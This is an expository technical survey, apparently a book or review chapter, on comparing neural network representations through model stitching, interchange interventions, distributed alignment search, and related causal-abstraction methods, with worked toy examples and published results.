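Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, score the result with a stitching penalty, the stitched network's loss minus the end network's own loss. If the loss is the error rate, a penalty of 3% means the stitched network misclassifies three more inputs per hundred. A penalty of zero or less means the end network performs at least as well with the other network's representation as with its own. They argue that the penalty is easier to interpret than the difference between a CKA of 0.8 and one of 0.9.

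The choice of map matters just as the choice of invariances does for a similarity measure. A map that could only reorder units would fail to connect A and B, but one that could rotate the representation would succeed. A very powerful map could learn the task by itself and make any two networks look compatible. Most researchers use an affine map, which takes weighted sums of the units and adds constants. They apply the same map at every image position in a convolutional network and at every token in a Transformer. Such a map cannot undo a shuffling of positions, whereas CKA would ignore the shuffling.

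To check that the map isn't learning the task itself, researchers also stitch from an untrained front network. Bansal and colleagues found that untrained front networks gave high penalties, especially at later layers. When they retrained the whole end network instead of a small map, they could no longer tell a trained front network from a random one. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) also suggests using random front networks to measure how much unwanted learning a map contributes.

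### Early results

*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced the method and called the combined networks "Franken-CNNs". The end network was AlexNet, an image classifier whose first guess is wrong for 43% of the photographs in the ImageNet test. The front networks had similar designs, but one was trained on ImageNet, one on Places (a collection of scenes), and one on both. Without a trained map, the combined networks were wrong more than 99% of the time. With a trained map, their error rates on ImageNet were as follows.

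| Cut after convolutional layer | Front trained on ImageNet | Front trained on both | Front trained on Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

The early layers were almost interchangeable, even between networks trained on objects and networks trained on scenes. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers encode images in a general way and that later layers are more specific to the task.

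Bansal and colleagues extended this to newer designs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they trained pairs of networks from different random seeds and stitched them at every layer. The error rose by at most about 3%. They also stitched networks trained with ImageNet's labels to self-supervised ones, which learn from unlabelled photographs, and the error rose by up to 5%. In a smaller version of that experiment the rise never exceeded 3%, although CKA varied from 0.35 to 0.9 between layers.

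Even networks trained with poor labels had useful early layers. Bansal and colleagues trained one network only to tell animals from objects and another with half of its labels replaced at random. The first half of either network's layers could replace the first half of a normal ten-class network, which then worked as well as before. This failed only when the replacement layers came from a network trained entirely on random labels.

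### Why one direction is not enough

If the task is to report the colour, A and D can be stitched in both directions, and both stitched networks are always right. From A to D, the map keeps the colour coordinate and discards the shape, turning (c, s) into (c, 0). From D to A, the map can pass (c, 0) on unchanged, because A's later layers use only the first coordinate.

Suppose A has a second output, which reports the shape from the sign of the second coordinate. D represents a red square and a red circle by the same vector, (1, 0), so A's later layers receive the same input for both, whatever the map does. The shape output is therefore the same for both pictures and correct for only one. This is also true of the blue pictures, so the stitched network's accuracy on shape is 50%, which is chance.

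A successful stitch shows that the front network's layer contains enough information for the end network to do the task. The layer may contain much more, and a stitch in the other direction could fail. A researcher who stitched only from A to D on colour could therefore mistakenly conclude from the perfect score that the representations were equivalent.

Bansal and colleagues treat this asymmetry as an advantage because it lets stitching show that one representation is better than another, whereas CKA can only show that they differ. When they stitched early layers from a network trained on 25,000 images into one trained on 10,000, the second network's accuracy improved. Layers from wider networks also improved narrower ones, but not the reverse.

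These experiments also showed that the middle layers needed the most data. Bansal and colleagues therefore trained the first three and last three layers of a network on only 5,000 images, froze them, and trained the rest on the full set. The network's accuracy was within 2% of that of a network trained normally.

### What the map learns to match

Researchers have to choose what the map should achieve in training, and this choice can change the result as much as the choice of networks. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, distinguish task loss matching, which trains the map on the stitched network's final answers, from direct matching, which fits the activations at the cut. Task loss matching can aim either for the true labels or for the end network's own outputs. In the notation above, the three objectives are

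$$\min_T \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(h(x), y\big), \qquad \min_T \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(h(x), g(x)\big), \qquad \min_T \mathbb{E}\,\big\|T f_{\le i}(x) - g_{\le j}(x)\big\|,$$

where $y$ is the true label and $\mathcal{L}$ penalises differences between two sets of class probabilities.

| Objective | What it forgives | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | Any internal difference, and any departure from the end network that gives the right answer | Wrong answers, even where the end network makes the same mistake |
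| End network's outputs | Any internal difference that leaves the answers unchanged | Departures from the end network's answers, right or wrong |
| Direct matching | Differences that an affine map can remove | All other differences in activations, including those that later layers ignore |

With D as the front network and A as the end network, the best direct match to A's (c, s) is (c, 0). This match misses half of A's variance, but the stitched network still names every colour correctly. Direct matching can therefore be scored by the distance that remains between the activations or by the accuracy of the stitched network, and the two scores can disagree.

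Direct matching can lose accuracy because it fits the directions with the most variance best, and Lampinen and colleagues found that a feature can matter to the output without taking up much variance. In Csiszárik and colleagues' tests with ResNet-20, a small image classifier, task loss matching usually kept nearly all of the end network's accuracy, and it kept 80% at the worst cut. Direct matching worked well at some layers and failed badly at others.

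Task loss matching detects compatible layers that direct matching misses, but it also indicates compatibility where there should be little.

### Late layers fit into early ones

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2022), in *Model Stitching*, trained 16 small image classifiers of ten to eighteen layers on CIFAR-10, each more than 90% accurate. They then stitched all 256 ordered pairs of networks, connecting every block of layers in the front network to every block in the end network. They expected each layer to fit only its counterpart and perhaps a few neighbours.

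A layer of the front network could be stitched to nearly every layer at the same or an earlier relative depth in the end network. For example, a layer three quarters of the way through one network could feed a layer a quarter of the way through another, and the stitched network would still be accurate. Stitching from early layers into late ones mostly failed. Most stitches involving untrained networks also failed, which suggests that the stitching maps weren't simply solving the task themselves.

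Hernandez and colleagues offer two explanations. Late layers may keep more detail about the image than researchers usually assume, or at least keep the class, which may be all the end network needs. Alternatively, the map may "hack" the end network by producing activations that it doesn't normally receive but still classifies correctly. To check for this, they measured how far the map's output was from the end network's usual activations. It was typically further away than the output of a map trained by direct matching, but the gap was smaller and less consistent than they had predicted, so the result was inconclusive.

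Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found better evidence for hacking. For each layer, they trained a detector to distinguish the activations for ordinary images from those for unrelated images. They then applied these detectors to the output of maps trained with true labels. In most cases, the detector could separate this output almost perfectly from the end network's normal activations, even though the stitched networks were highly accurate. The maps had started from a direct match, so training on the task had moved their output away from normal activations.

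Balogh and Jelasity also compared layers within a single network, where each layer should be most similar to itself. With task loss matching, this was true of only 64% of layers in ResNet-18 and 24% in a small vision Transformer. With direct matching, it was true of every layer. Between ResNet-18s trained from different seeds, task loss matching paired corresponding layers 35% of the time, compared with 66% for direct matching scored by accuracy and 96% for CKA.

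They recommend direct matching, but say that task loss matching is still suitable for showing that two representations are *not* functionally similar. If the end network fails even with a map that is free to use unusual activations, the representations are probably incompatible. This inference assumes that training found the best map, which nobody can guarantee.

### Stitching networks that use different cues

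In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) asked whether stitching can distinguish networks that solve the same task using different information. They placed handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with one colour for each digit, so that either the shape or the colour was enough to determine the label. They trained networks on altered versions of these images. In one version the background colour was random and only the digit predicted the label, in another the digit was random and only the colour predicted the label, and in a third there was no digit.

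The end network had learned to use shape. As in an ordinary stitching study, Smith and colleagues trained and tested the maps on the original images, where colour and shape go together. Every front network, including the one that had never seen a digit, was compatible with the end network at all five cuts they tried. Each stitched network was more accurate than the end network on its own.

A colour network might have passed on information about shape without using it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues stitched the colour network to an end network trained on grey digits, using only plain coloured images, which contained no shape information. The end network had been 99.0% accurate on digits, and the stitched network was 100% accurate on colours at every cut.

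They then tried stitching without a front network. In place of a layer's activations, they used thousands of noisy copies of each of ten random vectors, one per class. These also stitched successfully into the digit network. The table shows the percentage accuracy in similar tests with ResNet-50, a larger image classifier. The last column is the accuracy that the stitched network had to match.

| Front → end | Before block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Classifier | Baseline |
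|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → stylised ImageNet | 58.4 | 58.6 | 61.5 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylised ImageNet → ImageNet | 10.6 | 11.2 | 17.6 | 30.3 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |
| Ten ImageNet classes → birdsong | 15.4 | 19.0 | 25.0 | 46.2 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Clustered noise → ImageNet | 4.8 | 4.1 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |

In stylised ImageNet, texture no longer indicates what the object is, so a network has to rely on shape. The ordinary network, which relies more on texture, could be stitched into the shape network, but the reverse failed. Smith and colleagues think this was because the shape network was not very accurate even on its own images. In the birdsong test, the end network had learned to identify ten birds from pictures of their songs, and its last layer sorted photographs into ten classes with 88% accuracy.

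Smith and colleagues suggest that the stitches worked because the front layers had already grouped the inputs into tight clusters. When they added more noise to the random clusters, the accuracy fell. Algebra also supports this explanation, since an affine map can send ten points to any ten targets, provided that the points don't all lie in a space of fewer than nine dimensions. Once a layer has gathered each class around its own point, the map only has to send each point to a place where the end network gives the required label, regardless of what the clusters originally represented.

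In the example networks, we can stitch A into D and train the map to classify shape, letting D's "red" output stand for "square" and its "blue" output for "circle". The map that turns (c, s) into (s, 0) gets every answer right, although D has no representation of shape. Smith and colleagues did much the same with a real digit classifier. They stitched it to itself with every label shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8, and the stitching worked well, especially at later layers.

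They also found a problem with using stitching to rank representations. At some layers, stitching the colour network into the shape network raised accuracy above the end network's baseline, and so did stitching the shape network into the colour network. If higher accuracy meant a better representation, each would have to be better than the other. Stitching a network to itself could also raise its accuracy, so the map did more than translate between representations.

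Several of these tests train the map on a task that the end network never learned, which Bansal and colleagues did not do. But the test with coloured digits followed the usual procedure and still failed to separate colour from shape. The usual control would not have caught this, since an untrained front network lacks the tight clusters that make the stitch succeed. Successful stitching in earlier studies therefore could not have ruled out that the networks used different information, though these tests don't show that they did.

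The two networks are still functionally aligned in the strict sense, because the end network can do the stated task with the borrowed layer. But this doesn't show that both networks respond to the same features of the input. Researchers can separate the cues in the test images, for example by putting digits on the wrong backgrounds, if they know which cues might differ, but usually they don't.

### Inputs that the front network cannot tell apart

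Athanasiadis and colleagues propose a stricter test that does not require knowing the cues in advance. It uses invariances in another sense, meaning changes to an input that leave a network's representation the same. D is invariant to shape in this sense because it represents a red square and a red circle identically. If two networks rely on the same cues, inputs that have the same representation in one should have the same representation in the other.

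*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) had already used such inputs to compare networks. For two ResNet-18s trained normally from different seeds, CKA on ordinary images greatly overstated how many invariances they shared. Athanasiadis and colleagues use the same kind of inputs to train the stitching map.

They make a substitute for each training image $x$. They start with an image $x'$ of random noise, run it through the front network up to the cut, and measure how far its representation is from that of $x$:

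$$\frac{\|f_{\le i}(x') - f_{\le i}(x)\|}{\|f_{\le i}(x)\|}$$

They then adjust the pixels of $x'$ to reduce this distance, keeping the network fixed. After 200 steps, the front network represents the two images almost identically, although they may look nothing alike to a person. The substitutes depend on the front network and the cut, so each combination needs its own set.

The researchers then train the map on the substitutes, using the end network's own response to each substitute as the target. Suppose that the front network responds only to the background colour. It may represent a red image without a digit exactly as it represents a 0 on red. If the end network responds to shapes, it will respond quite differently to the two images, so the map learns to connect the front network's pattern for "0 on red" with the end network's response to an image with no digit. The stitched network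 then does badly on ordinary images. If both networks were insensitive to the same features, the targets would be nearly the same as before and the map would still work.

This works only if the target comes from the end network. If the target is the true label, the substitute has the same label as the original image and the front network represents the two images alike, so hardly anything changes. Athanasiadis and colleagues use true labels as a control. If the stitched network still performs well with true labels, the substitutes have kept the information that the front network needs.

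Functional latent alignment is a compromise between direct matching and matching the end network's outputs. It matches activations at the cut and at later layers, up to the one before the classifier. Like direct matching, it counts differences at the cut, but it also accounts for what later layers do with them.

### What the stricter test found

The main experiments stitched ResNet-18s at nine places and measured agreement probability with the intact end network, which had learned from ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The front network was one of four:

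- the end network itself;
- a network trained the same way from another seed;
- a self-supervised network with a classifier trained on top;
- a network trained on images in which coloured pixels gave away the class.

The network that relied on coloured pixels did barely better than chance on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Yet with standard stitching, its deep layers appeared highly compatible with the end network under every objective, including direct matching. The failure that Smith and colleagues found therefore also occurs with maps that are not trained on true labels.

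With the substitute images, the pixel network's agreement quickly fell to chance. Agreement fell less sharply for the other networks and, as expected, the self-supervised network lost more than the one from another seed. Direct matching scored lower than the other two objectives, which scored similarly. The control with true labels behaved much as it did in standard stitching, so poor substitute images cannot explain the drop.

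Another experiment tested whether the map would use a clue that neither network had learned. The front network had been trained on ten ImageNet classes and the end network on CIFAR-10. Athanasiadis and colleagues added class-specific pixel patterns to the images used to train the map, then compared agreement on test images with the right patterns and with patterns swapped between classes. Under standard stitching, the map relied on the patterns with every objective. With the substitutes, this reliance fell sharply, often to nearly zero.

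They also revisited a 2023 report by Balogh and Jelasity that robust and non-robust networks were functionally similar. A robust network has undergone adversarial training, which includes adversarial images (images with small changes designed to fool it). Such changes easily fool non-robust networks, so it would be surprising if the two kinds used the same cues. Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched them in every combination, using either ordinary or adversarial images.

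On ordinary images, standard stitching again made robust and non-robust networks look compatible, but the substitutes revealed clear differences between them. Two robust networks trained from different seeds agreed more than any other pair, including two non-robust networks. This fits *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, which found that adversarially trained networks shared more invariances. Matching the end network's outputs was unreliable in one setting. With a non-robust end network and adversarial images, the stitch broke down even without substitutes.

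The main results held for three other network designs and for larger images, but no objective was best in every case. On ImageNet images, matching the outputs of ViT-Base, a vision Transformer, failed the simplest check, which is to find that a network is compatible with itself. A low score from that combination could therefore reflect failed training rather than a difference between networks.

There is also no independent measure of functional similarity to check the new scores against. Athanasiadis and colleagues rely on cases where the right order seems clear, such as a network that uses coloured pixels and one that doesn't. These cases support their method strongly because they built in the difference themselves. A low score is harder to interpret for two normally trained networks, which may respond differently to synthetic images that began as noise but respond the same way as each other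 to every real photograph. Whether that counts as a difference depends on whether the researcher cares about ordinary inputs or any input the networks could receive.

A successful stitch does not show how the front network uses its own representation. If E is the front network, the map can read the colour from the second unit, which E does not use, just as a probe can. Finding out which unit E relies on requires changing a unit inside E and checking whether E's answer changes.

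## Do two networks respond alike when their internal states are changed?

Swapping values between inputs shows that the first of E's two units controls its answer. E's units have the values (1, 1) for a red square and (−1, −1) for a blue circle. If we copy the second value from the blue circle's pair into the red square's, we get (1, −1), and E still outputs red. If we copy the first value instead, we get (−1, 1), and E outputs blue.

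This kind of swap is an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. The base is the input whose internal state the experimenter changes, and the source is the input that supplies the new values. Overwriting the unit with zero or noise would also show whether it matters. But a value taken from another input has a known meaning, as Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) explain in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. The experimenter can therefore predict whether the output should change and what it should become.

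### Comparing a network with an algorithm

In causal abstraction, the prediction comes from an algorithm that the researcher writes, whose variables can also be swapped. For the colour task, a minimal algorithm stores the picture's colour in a variable P and then outputs P. If the base picture is red and the source picture is blue, replacing the base's value of P with the source's changes the output from red to blue.

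The researcher then proposes an alignment, which links each variable to a part of the network and gives a rule for translating activations into values. For E, P could correspond to the first unit, with positive numbers meaning red. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, define the algorithm $\mathcal{H}$ as an abstraction of the network $\mathcal{N}$ if

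$$\tau\big(\mathcal{N}_{i}(x)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

for every input $x$ and every intervention $i$, where $\tau$ is the translation. The left side changes the network and translates the result. The right side translates first and makes the matching change in the algorithm. If the two sides always agree, the algorithm correctly describes how the network gets from input to output, at the chosen level of detail.

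Trained networks rarely meet this standard exactly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output is the one that the algorithm predicts:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(b,s)\in\mathcal{D}} \mathbb{1}\big[\mathcal{N}_{s}(b) = \mathcal{H}_{s}(b)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of input pairs, and the subscript $s$ means that a value from source $s$ has replaced the one from base $b$. The four pictures form 16 pairs, including each picture paired with itself. Aligning P with E's first unit gives an IIA of 100%. Aligning it with the second gives 50%, because swapping that unit never changes the output, and the base and source have the same colour in half of the pairs. An IIA of 50% is therefore no evidence of a match here. Like a similarity score, IIA has to be compared with the value expected by chance.

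### Distributed alignment search

Swapping single units fails when a network spreads a variable over several units, as B does with colour. Suppose the base is a blue square, (−√2, 0), and the source is a red square, (0, √2). Copying the first unit's value gives (0, 0). B's later layers add the two coordinates and get 0, which doesn't indicate either colour. Over all 16 pairs, copying the first unit gives the predicted colour 8 times, the wrong colour twice and no answer 6 times.

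The swap works if we first rotate both states clockwise by 45 degrees, which turns them into (−1, 1) and (1, 1). The first coordinate now represents the colour. Copying it from the second state into the first gives (1, 1), and rotating back gives (0, √2), which is B's normal response to a red square. All 16 swaps then have the predicted effect.

Here we know the right rotation because we built B from A. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds it by training:

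1. Run the frozen network on a base and a source input and record its state at one layer.
2. Rotate both states with the same matrix $Q$.
3. Replace a fixed number of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's.
4. Rotate the result back and let the later layers produce an output.
5. Compare this output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust $Q$ to reduce the error.
6. After training, measure the IIA, ideally on new pairs.

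Steps 2 to 4 amount to

$$\hat{h} = Q^{-1}\big((I-D)\,Q h_{\text{base}} + D\,Q h_{\text{source}}\big),$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with ones for the coordinates to replace and zeros elsewhere. The coordinates that $D$ selects form a subspace, a set of directions that can cut across all the units. Researchers usually restrict $Q$ to rotations and reflections, because a flexible enough map could match a network to almost any algorithm.

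Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a task from psychology. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the objects are the same within both pairs or different within both pairs. They trained a three-layer network to solve the task perfectly, then asked which of three algorithms it followed. The table gives the best IIA at the first layer for DAS and for two methods limited to whole units. One searches through groups of units, and the other uses the unit-based alignment closest to the rotation DAS found.

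| What the algorithm stores | DAS | Search over groups of units | Closest unit-based alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

All three algorithms solve the task, so the network's answers could not show which one it used. The network computes whether each pair matches, but no group of units in the search held the result on its own. At the third layer, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was close to 0.50 for all three algorithms, probably because the network had already combined the two comparisons.

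A high IIA can still give a mistaken idea of what a network has computed. Geiger and colleagues also studied a version of BERT that decides whether one sentence follows from another, where the sentences differ by a single word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. At the ninth layer they found a subspace that behaved perfectly like a variable for whether the first word implies the second. But a second rotation split this subspace into parts that stored the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The network was storing the two words rather than the relation between them, and the swap worked because it moved both identities together. In the equality network, the same test gave an IIA of only 0.51, so that network did store the relation.

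To test whether DAS can create behaviour that a network doesn't have, Geiger and colleagues applied it to untrained networks, which performed at chance. DAS could not raise the IIA in small networks. The IIA rose only when the layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input, because such a wide layer contains many random mechanisms that the search can find. Wide layers therefore make IIA less trustworthy, much as they inflate CKA.

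Pîslar and colleagues found that an algorithm can also fit a network only partly. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers, and tested seven algorithms that differ in which numbers they have already added. Up to the fourth layer, the model kept the three numbers separate. At the eleventh, only the algorithm that stored the complete sum fitted. Between these layers, no informative algorithm fitted fully, although the one that had added the first two numbers fitted better than those that started with another pair. They concluded that the model was at different stages of the calculation for different inputs.

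The algorithm that stored the complete sum had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% at every layer, including those where no addition had taken place. We learn very little from this score because the algorithm has no intermediate steps that could be wrong. A high IIA is more informative when the algorithm is more detailed, because detailed algorithms are harder to match.

### Swapping states between two networks

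DAS compares a network with an algorithm. Two networks may match the same algorithm but encode its variables in incompatible ways, just as two people can keep the same count, one in Roman numerals and the other in Arabic numerals. Comparing two networks directly requires moving part of one network's state into the other.

Moving internal states between two networks is easy when both are fine-tuned copies of the same model, because their parts still correspond. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) does this with language models whose fine-tuning led them to prefer harmful answers. It moves the outputs of selected attention heads, components that carry information between positions in a text, from one model to another without rotating them. For its other interventions, it compares the selected heads with random sets of heads from the same layers.

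Networks trained separately need a translation. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, learns one rotation for each network, which turns its states into a shared set of coordinates. To move information from network $i$ to network $j$, one rotates both states, replaces the chosen coordinates, and undoes $j$'s rotation:

$$\hat{h}_j = Q_j^{-1}\big((I-D)\,Q_j h_j + D\,Q_i h_i\big).$$

With two networks, there are four possible routes: from the first to the second, from the second to the first, and from each network to itself. Grant trains both rotations on all four at once. Each route's success rate is its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), and the reported score is the lowest of the four, so a high score requires every route to succeed.

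This is stricter than stitching, which can pass the colour from E to A through E's unused second unit. If Model Alignment Search used that unit, information would still pass from E to A, but putting A's colour into it would not affect E's answer. IIA would be 50% on the route from A to E and for swaps within E. The search therefore has to find a direction that E uses, and IIA can then reach 100% on every route.

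All five example networks can be aligned perfectly in this way on the colour task, even though D has lost the shape information and their CKA scores vary. Swaps test only information that affects the measured behaviour, and none of these networks outputs the shape. This is a strength if the researcher is studying a particular behaviour, but a weakness if the aim is to compare everything that a layer contains.

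The researcher can choose how much to transfer. Transferring everything that affects behaviour should make the receiving network continue as the source would have. Transferring a single variable requires a prediction about that variable, as in DAS. When everything is transferred, the two rotations can be combined into a map that works like a stitch. Comparing ten networks would take ten rotations instead of 90 one-way stitching maps, although Grant only compared two networks at a time.

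### The counting experiments

Grant's main tests used networks trained to count. In the basic task, a network receives between 1 and 20 items of three kinds, followed by a trigger symbol. It must then produce one response per item and an end symbol. The networks learn only by predicting the next symbol and are never given the count as a number. Some were recurrent networks, which carry one state forward and update it at each symbol. Others were two-layer Transformers, which can use all the earlier symbols directly. All were more than 99.99% accurate.

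Suppose the receiving network has processed five items and the source has processed two. If the count transfers, the receiving network should produce two responses after the trigger and then stop. A trial succeeds only if every symbol that the count determines is correct.

Recurrent networks trained on this task from different seeds passed the test. The information that controlled their behaviour fitted into about 4 of the 128 dimensions, and both Model Alignment Search and DAS worked at that size. Stitching was nearly perfect with a rank-2 map, which can transmit only two dimensions.

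Stitching needed fewer dimensions than Model Alignment Search for two reasons. A stitch can draw on information that the source network stores but never uses. It also replaces the receiving network's whole state, so it only has to produce one state that works for each behaviour. Model Alignment Search replaces only some of the coordinates, and the new values have to work with the ones left in place. The smaller number of dimensions for stitching therefore doesn't mean that the networks count in two dimensions.

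Recurrent networks and Transformers scored low when Grant compared them with each other, although CKA and RSA gave higher scores. An earlier study, *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025), explains how the networks differ. Recurrent networks keep a running count that goes up with each item and down with each response, whereas the Transformers recompute the count from the sequence at every step, adding 1 for each item and subtracting 1 for each response. Grant, Goodman and McClelland also proved that Transformers with too few attention layers have to work this way. A single state in the recurrent network therefore has no counterpart at a single position in the Transformer.

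A low score can also reflect where the experimenter made the swap. In an earlier version of the experiments, Grant swapped the state at one position between Transformers trained from different seeds. Only 8.7% of swaps succeeded, although CKA was 0.96 and RSA was 0.78. These networks probably solve the task in the same way, by recomputing the total from the whole sequence at each step. A swap at one position fails because the next step uses the original symbols, so the change has no effect. The later version can swap the states at every position from the start of the sequence up to a chosen point. The early result shows that high geometric similarity does not guarantee that a particular swap will work, but it is poor evidence that the two Transformers use different methods.

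Some of Grant's RSA scores were also oddly low, partly because they were computed with Spearman's correlation. With Pearson's correlation, the same tables of distances agreed almost perfectly. The contrast between RSA and causal measures in these experiments therefore depends partly on the default choice of correlation, and RSA's low scores don't show that geometric comparison fails in general.

Comparing networks trained on different tasks is more informative. Grant trained other recurrent networks to round the number of items to the nearest multiple of three, or to give the remainder after division by four. DAS matched each kind of network to an algorithm with a single numerical variable. But that variable transferred less well between networks trained on different tasks than the DAS scores would predict if the networks represented numbers in the same way. Two networks can therefore match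 similar algorithms without having interchangeable internal representations of number.

Networks trained on arithmetic gave a similar result. Grant could exchange the count in a counting network with an arithmetic network's record of how many operations remained, but exchanging it with the running total was harder, even when both were limited to the same range of numbers. This suggests that the arithmetic networks use different representations for a quantity they count down and one they calculate with. The experiments used small networks with only two seeds per task, so they show what the method can detect but provide little evidence about larger models.

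Two networks might follow the same algorithm even if no rotation makes their variables interchangeable. Sun and Toneva (2026) test for this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, without identifying the algorithm. They alter components that do not affect a network's answers, producing variants that must still follow the same algorithm. They then check whether a variant's representations are closer to those of the original or to those of the other network. If the two networks share an algorithm, the original and the other network should each be closer about half the time. Their score, congruity, is 1 in that case and 0 if the original is always closer.

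Sun and Toneva checked the method on Transformers they had programmed by hand to detect whether a list was a permutation of the numbers 1 to 10. Congruity averaged 0.43 among four algorithms that sort the list, and 0.01 between these and two that count. They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on a task that requires working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier findings that the families solve the task with different components. Two Pythia models were unexpectedly close to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why. The method doesn't require a description of the algorithm, but somebody must already have worked out which components matter.

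### States that the network never produces

The swaps in E gave the states (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which E never produces naturally because its units always agree. B never produces (0, 0) naturally either. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that interventions often produce such states, and they ask when this undermines an experiment.

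Combining coordinates from two natural states can easily produce a state outside the natural range. Suppose a network's natural states for some class fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the rightmost state, $(r, 0)$, and the second from the top state, $(0, r)$, gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and so outside the disc. The same thing happens with nearly every other shape. The exception is a box with sides parallel to the axes, because any combination of its coordinates stays inside.

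Grant, Han and colleagues found such shifts with three widely used methods, including a form of DAS applied to a 7-billion-parameter language model. In each case, the altered states differed more from the natural ones than the natural ones did from each other.

Many conclusions drawn from an unnatural state still hold if its difference from natural states does not change the output of later layers. The unnatural part of E's (1, −1) is in the second unit, which E does not use, so the result is still valid evidence that the first unit controls the answer. It would be weaker evidence about how an intermediate step responds, because the difference might affect that step and then cancel out later.

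An altered state is harmful when it activates a mechanism that is normally inactive. Grant, Han and colleagues built a small example with three hidden units, each of which outputs 0 unless its input exceeds a threshold. The network answers "class A" if the sum of their activations is above 0, and "class B" otherwise. Each class has two natural inputs. The experimenter tries to change the network's answer from B to A by adding the average difference between the two classes to the B states.

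| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| First B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Second B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B input, altered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B input, altered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |

Both answers change as predicted, but the first altered input gets its answer from unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. An experimenter who looked only at the answers would wrongly conclude that the first intervention had shown how the network normally recognises class A.

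The damage may also appear only in some contexts. Grant, Han and colleagues extended the example by adding a third class, C, and a signal from elsewhere in the network. When the signal is 0.8, the first altered state gives the answer C, although natural states would not. Testing the intervention only with a weak signal would miss this, and nobody can test every context.

Their remedy is to keep the altered states close to natural ones. After a swap, the researcher knows which values the variables should have. They collect natural states that have those values, average them to get a target $h_{\text{CL}}$, and add a penalty when training the rotation:

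$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \frac{1}{2}\|\hat{h} - h_{\text{CL}}\|^2 - \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\hat{h}\cdot h_{\text{CL}}}{\|\hat{h}\|\,\|h_{\text{CL}}\|}.$$

The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction as the target. Grant, Han and colleagues call this the counterfactual latent loss. In the 7-billion-parameter model, giving this loss a small weight brought the altered states closer to natural ones without lowering IIA.

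Grant, Han and colleagues also tested a version of the penalty that applies only to the directions in which the variables lie. On artificial data with ten classes, it cut the distance between altered and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99% with either method. Rotations trained with the penalty also worked better on classes left out of training. This is the best evidence that unnatural states matter in practice, because it shows that two rotations with almost the same IIA can differ in how well they generalise. But it comes from a simple simulation, and the researchers acknowledge that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden mechanisms. They also have no general method for telling harmful shifts from harmless ones.

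Staying close to natural states can prevent an experimenter from telling which unit a network uses. In E, turning a red state into a natural blue one means changing both units, from (1, 1) to (−1, −1), and the penalty would favour a rotation that does this. The output would then change as predicted whichever unit E uses. Separating two signals that always occur together requires a state in which they disagree, which the network never produces by itself. The experimenter therefore has to use an unnatural state and check what else it affects.

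### Systems that can be recorded but not changed

Experimenters can set any activation in an artificial network, but they have much less control over a brain. The closest equivalent to a swap is optogenetics, which uses light to control genetically targeted neurons, but it does not give one brain the exact pattern of activity that another had. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), researchers have used such techniques to implant false memories by manipulating specific groups of neurons. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) explains that this precision is mostly limited to rodents. In macaques and humans, drugs and electrical stimulation usually affect broader circuits, and stimulating the same memory circuits can improve or impair memory depending on the timing, the task and the state of the brain.

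More recordings cannot make up for a lack of interventions. Jalaldoust and Zabeh (2025), in *A Causal Formulation of Spike-Wave Duality*, apply a general theorem about causation to a dispute over whether waves of brain activity influence behaviour or only accompany the firing of individual neurons. However much data is collected by observation, settling the dispute requires either assumptions about the causal structure or a suitable experiment. The same holds for E, whose two units would be identical in every recording.

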